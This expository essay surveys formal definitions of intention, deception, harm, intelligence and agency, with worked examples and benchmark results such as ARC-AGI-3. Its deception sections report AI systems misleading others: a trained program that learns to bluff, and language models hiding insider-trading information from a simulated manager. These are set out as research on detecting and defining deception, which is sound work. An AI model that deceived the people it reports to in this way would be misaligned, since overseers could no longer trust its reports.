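In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth $20,000 and the insurer pays $50,000, so the fire earns him $30,000 and doing nothing earns him nothing. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would earn him $50,000, so he intends the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still earn him nothing, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows that he will.

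Formally, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of variables O in a setting *e* (the values of all the noise variables) if there are a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y (including *e* for those in O), and an alternative policy π̂ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with each variable in Y fixed, in its settings, to its value under π]

and no smaller sets would do. The last clause excludes the car, since fixing the payment is enough. Y can be larger than O because people sometimes act for several reasons, none sufficient alone. The settings exclude luck. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the app's algorithm didn't intend that viewing time.

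This definition builds on actual causation. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They apply this to a man who, while driving to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't kill his uncle intentionally, because in his model the pedestrian was someone else.

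An observer usually knows neither the agent's utilities nor its model, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test in which the observer fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent's policy changes. The two definitions agree if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. One test case is CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. A program trained with the coin always at the right-hand end kept running to that end even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so it didn't intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in varied places did adapt.

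Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When they gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", it dropped hints, stopping if the user's message already contained "banana" but not if it contained "apple". The test worked less well in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. They suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the explosive until the user named it, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, adding a sentence to a prompt is a poor intervention, because it can change much more than the outcome it is supposed to fix.

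### Deception

In 2023 Ward and other colleagues had used an earlier version of this definition to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. It starts with belief. Let *d*₁ be what an agent would do if it observed that a proposition φ is true, and *d*₀ what it would do if it observed that φ is false. The agent believes φ if it actually does *d*₁ and *d*₁ ≠ *d*₀. Then S deceives T about φ if:

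1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it knows which it is. It defends or retreats, and the enemy sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats.

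When the army is weak, all three conditions hold. Always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points on average. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the honest policy of retreating when weak would earn 3, so the army intends to prevent the attack. The enemy believes the army is strong, because it doesn't attack, just as if it had seen a strong army, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. The army doesn't believe it is strong, because it would defend whatever it observed. For the same reason, it doesn't believe it is weak, although it has seen that it is. The definition infers beliefs only from decisions, so information that doesn't affect a decision doesn't count as a belief.

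Suppose that a weak army follows the honest policy, but its scouts miscount and report that it is strong. The army defends, and the enemy again falsely believes that it is strong and does not attack. But this army would have retreated after an accurate count, so it believes the falsehood too. The third condition fails, so the army has not deceived the enemy.

Sahbane and colleagues trained a program to play the army, and without safeguards it learned to bluff. When they added a check that tested the three conditions in every possible setting and rejected deceptive policies, the program learned the best honest policy instead. Removing the causal link from the army's action to the enemy's decision during training also prevented bluffing. But in a second game, where a player could gain only by influencing the other, a program trained this way learned nothing. The definition is precise enough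 for a computer to apply, at least in one-step games with few settings and a fixed opponent.

### Harm

Richens and colleagues start from the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, which is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action *a* with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If the circumstances were *x* and the outcome was *y*, the harm is

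*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(Y_ā = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, U(ā, *x*, *y*\*) − U(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y*\* that the default might have produced, and U is the affected person's utility.

Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, so 80 per cent survive (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0.1 for treatment 2 and zero for treatment 1.

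A trial that records only who survives can't detect this difference. Its survival rates are consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment, and an exact figure requires knowing how the treatment works. The definition therefore does only moderately well on measurability, but it is fruitful. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the system can retrain. They also applied the definition to a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

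A rival definition by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern compares the person's utility with a default level and with the utility other actions would have produced. Richens and colleagues object that this definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful, and that it is too hard to compute for continuous quantities such as doses.

### The choice of variables

All these definitions are relative to a model, which someone has to choose. In the forest example, suppose we add a variable M that is true if the arsonist dropped a match and there was no lightning, and write "fire = lightning or M". The forest still burns in exactly the same cases, but if we hold M at its actual value, false, the fire depends on the lightning alone. The lightning is now the only cause, and the match is not even part of a cause.

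Halpern considers this a feature, because a modeller who includes such a variable cares whether the lightning was responsible. The reply works well for another of his examples, where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. A model with only the throws can't distinguish the children. Adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle makes Suzy's throw the only cause, and anyone watching could check those variables. The reply works less well for the forest, because M only reflects the modeller's interest in the lightning, and a defence lawyer would have a motive to include it.

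The definition of harm has a similar problem, because the amount of harm depends on the chosen default action. If the default is treatment 2 instead of no treatment, and the two treatments' effects are independent, the expected harm of treatment 1 rises from zero to 0.16, because 20 per cent of its patients die and treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent of those. Richens and colleagues suggest taking the default from the context, for example a placebo when judging a drug and standard practice when judging a doctor's negligence. That is reasonable, but people must then agree on a standard of care before they can calculate harm.

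Intention has a firmer standard, because the right model is the agent's own. But for a trained network, nobody knows what that model is.

### What does a language model believe?

The definition of deception requires beliefs, and these are hard to identify in a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, propose that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by modelling it as a rational agent with that belief. This resembles Ward's definition, and it doesn't require the belief to be stored as a sentence in the network. If we know that a dog wants food, we can infer its beliefs about the food from where it looks, but with a language model we are unsure of the goals as well as the beliefs. The model's apparent beliefs also change with the prompt, and it may treat a description of a situation as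 an instruction to play a role. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there is often no action that shows which statement it believes.

Some researchers therefore leave mental states out. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) omits intention from its definition because researchers haven't settled whether the concept is useful for language models. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This definition is easier to apply by measurement, but it comes close to including a stick insect's camouflage, which Smith and colleagues give as an example of deception without any strategy. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. Ward's definition probably classifies this model correctly as not intending to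 mislead her, because it would presumably still give the wrong answer if she were certain to be misled anyway.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran experiments bearing on belief and intention with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one, he told a model to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run had the same text and so the same internal state, yet the models' later reports of their choice were spread across all ten options. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9 per cent. So what a model later reports is weak evidence of what it believed earlier.

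In another experiment, each model played a trader who had used inside information and had to report to a manager. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured the false answer before any random sampling of words. With no money at stake, this preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager didn't already know about the tip. An agent can't intend an effect that it believes it can't cause, so the difference suggests that misleading the manager was part of the reason for the answer. But the difference depended heavily on how he worded the question. With positive wording it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, and with negative wording only 8 and 1. A follow-up on how the prompt described the manager's belief was inconclusive.

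Shkolnikov argues that even this doesn't show that the models had a deceptive objective of their own, because the prompt or the training data may have supplied it. Concealment was 48 points higher in Gemma and 24 points higher in Qwen when the model was told outright to hide the source than when it was given only a motive to do so. Where a goal came from matters for whether the model is an agent with its own goals, but the causal definition of deception doesn't depend on it, just as a press officer who misleads reporters on her employer's orders still deceives them.

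## Is there a mathematical definition of intelligence?

The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). After comparing what psychologists and AI researchers had written about intelligence, Legg and Hutter settled on the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

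The agent is a policy π. An environment μ returns a numerical reward with each observation, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter use rewards because many systems can't follow instructions in words, which is also why people train dogs with treats. The total reward in any environment can't exceed 1.

For example, an environment might give a reward of 1/8 at the third step, 1/16 at the fourth and so on, but only if the agent's latest action differs from the one before. An agent that alternates between two actions receives a total of 1/4. One that picks between them at random receives 1/8 on average, and one that repeats the same action receives nothing.

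The universal intelligence of a policy combines its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- Υ(π), a capital upsilon, is the intelligence of the policy π.
- The sum runs over all environments μ whose probabilities a program can compute and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- *K*(μ) is the description length of μ, the number of bits in the shortest program for it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
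- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit. No program on the reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1, and so does Υ.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation of the data. On an intelligence test, the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also yields those four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number series shows that people who write intelligence tests value simplicity, but not that simple environments should count for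 exponentially more.

The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. A program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than one that acts at random. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than the first program because it can only play chess. If the shortest program for chess had 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to its score. Legg and Hutter are unsure where people would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as well as people. If so, the formula would differ greatly from how people use the word "intelligent".

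### AIXI

The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000. It uses the weight of each environment as that environment's initial probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, assuming that it will choose later actions in the same way.

Suppose there were only three environments: a coin game described in 2 bits, a maze in 3 and a card game in 5. (Real descriptions would be far longer.) Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI starts by giving them probabilities of about 61.5, 30.8 and 7.7 per cent. If it then sees something that cannot happen in the coin game, the probability of the maze rises to 80 per cent and that of the card game to 20 per cent.

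AIXI gets the highest score because Υ is a policy's expected reward under these starting probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that maximal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is the same as optimality for a Bayesian with the same starting probabilities. So the most intelligent agent is one that maximises expected utility under a particular set of beliefs.

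Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute *K*. Even if one could, calculating the expected reward over all possible futures would be infeasible. AIXI is also separate from its environment, unlike the embedded agents that Demski and Garrabrant describe. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of those environments contains a machine that runs AIXI. It can consider the possibility that an action will end its rewards, but not that the action will damage the computer doing its reasoning. Legg and Hutter also had to keep the reward signal outside the agent's control, because a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards could set them to the maximum and do nothing else.

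### The choice of reference machine

Now suppose that two agents, A and B, earn the following rewards in the three environments:

| | Coin game | Maze | Card game | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.266 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.216 |

A is more intelligent. But on a different reference machine, the shortest program for the maze might be 2 bits long and the one for the coin game 3 bits. This swaps the two weights, so B scores 0.291 and A scores 0.178, although both agents behave exactly as before.

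Switching reference machines changes a string's description length by at most the length of a translator between the machines, which is negligible for long strings. But Legg and Hutter's formula puts description length in an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can multiply an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

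Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can matter. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they construct a "trap" environment that behaves exactly like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it gets no reward from then on. They then choose a reference machine that gives the trap, say, 100 times the weight of the usual mixture.

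An AIXI that uses this machine expects a reward of at most 1/101 (about 0.0099), out of a possible 1, if it departs from the policy of doing nothing. It therefore does nothing for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. It never discovers its mistake, because the trap and the usual mixture predict the same observations until it departs from the policy. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

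This AIXI's intelligence score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum when we measure it with an ordinary reference machine. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if we use a rigged machine instead. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get stuck with a policy that is right only a third of the time, worse than tossing a coin.

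Nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural machine, which makes it hard to forbid contrived ones. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine would not exclude the rigged machine in the example. That machine needs at most seven extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. A translator in the other direction has to describe little more than the ordinary machine and the policy, and the "do nothing" policy is very short. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

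Dropping the weights doesn't help. We could call one agent more intelligent than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that no policy beats any other in this sense over all computable environments, because wherever two policies first act differently, some environment rewards one action forever and punishes the other. Carnap's fallback, a comparative concept without numbers, therefore ranks no agent above another here.

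Legg and Hutter's definition is exact once a reference machine is fixed, and it has been fruitful, although some of its most important theorems weaken the case for it. Leike and Hutter themselves conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence. The definition is weakest on measurability. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a practical test is hard to build because the measure is computable only in the limit. Any test that samples environments also needs a reference machine.

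José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, from the late 1990s, comes closer to a usable test. It replaces *K* with a computable measure that also counts running time. The test consists of letter series to continue, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m, with complexity 9) and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g, with complexity 12). People who took it got plausible results. But it tests only how well someone predicts patterns, since nothing the person does affects what comes next.

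### Chollet's definition

A program could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up its actions in an enormous table of what AIXI would do for the first so many steps. Legg and Hutter accept that a lookup table can be intelligent, since they care only about what a system can do. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, disagrees. He argues that developers can buy any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills:

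*I* = average over tasks *T* of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on solving it. The sum runs over every course of practice *C* that gets the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is the probability of each. The other three quantities are fractions of the description length of the shortest program that solves the task:

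- *P*, for priors, is the part of that program's information that the system has before it starts practising.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant information in the practice that is new to the system at each step.
- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the part still missing if we have both the system's starting state and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two learners each start with 200 of them, so *P* is 0.2. Even with the starting state and the best program from practice, 500 bits of the solution are still missing, so *GD* is 0.5. Ana learns everything the first time she sees it and needs 300 bits of experience, so her score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. Ben forgets much of what he sees and has to learn it again, so he needs 800 bits and his score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. If they reach the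 same skill, Ana is twice as intelligent on this task.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity. Suppose the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", which fails if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. The example shows that the simplest rule can fail, but not that it usually does, since we could just as easily invent a point on which the longer program fails.

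He does not attempt a universal scale. He says that the choice of tasks and their values is subjective, that other definitions may be equally valid, and that for now we can sensibly measure only human-like intelligence. This is more candid than hiding the choice in a reference machine. But his formula also relies on description lengths, so it is about as exact as Legg and Hutter's and no more measurable. It has produced few theorems but has led to a series of tests.

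### The ARC tests

Chollet's paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows, on average, about three pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. Solving the puzzles is supposed to require only what infants know about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. Because the puzzles are new and come with so few examples, priors and experience should be roughly the same for everyone, so they don't have to be calculated. The score is the fraction of puzzles solved, not the *I* of the formula.

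In the latest version, the test-taker explores small games without instructions and has to work out the goal as well as the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions the test-taker needs to solve a game it hasn't seen before, and sets the target at human level or better. This makes scores easy to compare, but a system that calculates for an hour before each move counts as efficient if it makes few moves.

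In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published two scores for OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. They appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

| Harness | What the model keeps between steps | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
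| Provider Adapter | its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | about $19,000 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent, well above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

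ARC Prize declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the same worry about the whole series, that it may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

Chollet's formula suggests another reason for caution, because everything a model learned in training before it plays a game counts as a prior, and nobody has measured how much of that helped Astra. In 2019 he wrote that developers shouldn't use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, and a model trained on vast amounts of text presumably has more. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but we can't calculate *GD*/(*P* + *E*) from it.

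### Human tests for machines

Psychologists already have a working concept of general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, *g*, summarizes this pattern statistically. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence mostly without referring to this work.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are an exception. By their definition, an AGI is a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities into groups according to how people's test scores vary together. They derive ten abilities from it, each worth 10 points, and a system with 100 points is an AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, from 2023 and 2025:

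| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This definition is the easiest of the three to measure, but the least exact. The paper describes each task and gives examples, but people grade the answers by hand and may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 with no ability to store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that the abilities depend on one another and proposes other ways of combining the scores. GPT-5 scores 57 per cent with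 an ordinary average but zero with a geometric average, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

Whether the definition will be fruitful depends on whether the scores predict anything else. Human intelligence test scores predict school results fairly well. But the theory's groups come from correlations among people, which may not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that a test for humans relies on the assumption that the person taking it isn't just a collection of special programs for answering test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that their total score directly predicts which jobs AI will automate. Until someone finds laws that connect the total to other things, it resembles the psychological scores that Carnap said researchers had abandoned.

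Some comparisons, however, don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. Leike and Hutter proved that no such ranking exists over all computable environments, but one can exist over a short list of human abilities.

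## Can mathematics say which systems are agents?

A theory of agents needs a way to tell which systems are agents. Legg and Hutter's formula only scores an agent that somebody has already picked out. The causal definitions of intention and deception also require this choice, because whoever builds the model has to mark certain variables as decisions. It is obvious who is deciding in chess, but less obvious in a company or an ant colony, or when a chatbot controls a dozen other programs.

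Many biologists and philosophers start from conditions that Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate them as four:

- individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings;
- source of action: the system's actions originate in the system itself;
- normativity: the system has goals or norms that regulate how it interacts with its surroundings;
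- adaptivity: the system steers what happens to it in the light of those goals.

The usual test case is a thermostat. Suppose it checks a room's temperature once an hour and turns the heater on if it is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The thermostat has a casing, works its own switch, seems to aim at 20 degrees, and responds to the temperature. On a generous reading it meets all four conditions, yet few people would call it an agent. The conditions don't settle whether it is one, because "goal" and "itself" are about as vague as "agent".

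### What AI developers call an agent

AI companies now sell many products as agents, but Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, report that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. To build a database of 67 such products, they used four loose properties. An agentic system can achieve a goal without precise instructions, acts on the world with little human involvement, behaves as if it were pursuing an objective, and makes and carries out long plans. A system had to have some combination of these "to some significant degree", and they excluded any that was not meaningfully more agentic than the ChatGPT of 2024. These criteria work for a catalogue, but two careful people could apply them and produce different lists.

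In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) compares definitions that companies have published. Anthropic defines an agent as a system in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application, which could include a program that uses a model to choose which of two steps to run next. Neither definition covers a robot that learned to walk without any language model, although researchers have called such systems agents for decades. Bent proposes three minimum requirements: a lasting, measurable effect on the environment, pursuit of goals through planning in several steps (which rules out the thermostat), and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions.

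Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents, which generate a policy, from systems that only execute one. The thermostat executes a policy that its designer fixed in advance, as does a spacecraft following a mission plan with prepared branches for emergencies. A language model with access to tools can receive a goal in ordinary words and work out a course of action that nobody had written down. Foster acknowledges that the model is itself a fixed function while it runs, so he bases the distinction on whether designers have to list the relevant behaviours or supply a model of the task, not on new behaviour alone. The distinction is useful to engineers, but his slogan that an agent "pursues a goal" uses the word that a formal definition would have to explain.

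### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that whether a system is an agent depends on how we can best predict it. From the physical stance, we predict what it will do from its construction and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. The physical stance works better for a thrown stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. We can often predict a chess computer's moves by looking for good ones, so the intentional stance works better there.

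Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. An observer considers a set of devices, each of which is a rule from inputs to outputs, and a set of agents, each of which has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. Every rule and every goal has a starting weight. *M*_device is the weighted average of the probabilities that the rules give to the system's observed actions, and *M*_agent is the same average for the goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

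P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device).

The thermostat could follow one of four rules: always on, always off, on when cold, or on when warm. Suppose the observer also considers two goals, staying close to 20 degrees and getting as hot as possible, and assumes that neither devices nor agents make mistakes. After she sees the thermostat turn the heater on in the cold and off in the warm, one of the four rules and one of the two goals still fit. The probability that it is an agent is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67 per cent. If she had considered ten goals, of which only one fits, the probability would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.25), or 29 per cent. Further observation wouldn't change these probabilities, because the remaining rule and goal predict the same actions. Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as being on a "knife edge" because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

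More complicated systems are easier to classify. Their example is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The network reacts to each position without searching ahead, so in a sense it is a pure device. But describing it as one would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words.

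Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons. The devices could react only to their last move and whatever was directly in front of them. The odds below follow from the probabilities that the two explanations gave to each path:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
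|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The third result shows that an agent doesn't have to be efficient. The balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route to it was strong evidence of a goal.

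On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation was better by about a trillion to one. When they allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation was better by hundreds of trillions to one. The triangle's behaviour was the same in both calculations, so the difference came from the observer's assumptions about agents.

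This dependence on the observer is deliberate, and the paper's subtitle calls the definition relative. Considering every possible program, weighted by its description length, would remove the dependence but create a new difficulty. A device could then be any program, including one that contains a goal and a method of planning for it. The planning method adds only a fixed number of bits, so describing an agent as a device never takes many more bits than describing its goal. The odds in favour of "agent" therefore can't exceed a fixed limit, however much behaviour is observed. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty wouldn't apply to their agents' planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals, though the theory doesn't determine how heavy it should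 be.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper argues that a definition of agency can't depend only on what a system actually does, because a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything designed to do so. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

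To make this exact, they extend structural causal models by pairing each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

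The mechanisms here are the slipperiness of the ice, the odds of the cheese being on each side, and the mouse's decision rule. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times out of four, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will switch. It will also switch if the experimenter moves the cheese to the left.

Their procedure for finding agents consists of experiments like these:

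1. Take two variables, including mechanisms, and hold all the others fixed. Change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Take each arrow from one mechanism to another, say from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. Check whether V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, and whether it stops responding when V no longer affects anything. If both are true, call the arrow terminal.
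3. If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, then V is a decision and W is something that the decision-maker values for its own sake. Decisions and values that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the arrow from the odds for the cheese to the decision rule is terminal. The mouse responds to those odds only as long as its choice affects where it ends up. The arrow from the ice to the decision rule isn't terminal, because the mouse stops responding to the ice if the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets cheese. The procedure therefore finds one agent, which chooses a direction, values cheese, and treats its position only as a means to the cheese.

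Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds exactly the right agents under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter has changed. Another is that an agent whose options are equally good always picks the same one, so its policy never changes without a reason. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions that respond to the experiments, but it may also report some that don't exist. The theorem covers ideal agents, so experiments are needed to show how well the procedure works on real animals or programs.

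If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a program that has finished reinforcement learning generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, although the training process would have. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Anyone who asks whether a trained network is an agent therefore has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network together with its training. Some systems can adapt without retraining. A language model passes this test on its own if it stops using a command after reading that the command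 now deletes files instead of copying them.

The definition has already helped correct some mistakes. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues argued that a recommendation system would have no incentive to change a user's opinions if it maximised the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to the recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the policy that the system learns. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which counts as evidence that it influences them in a goal-directed way. Everitt and colleagues' diagram didn't show this because it had no variables for mechanisms.

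*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition under the name "functional agency", to separate agency from consciousness, which the definition doesn't require. The definition is precise, but testing it requires an experimenter to change what a system's actions do and then give the system a chance to detect the change. This is easy in a simulation but hard when the system is a company or a government.

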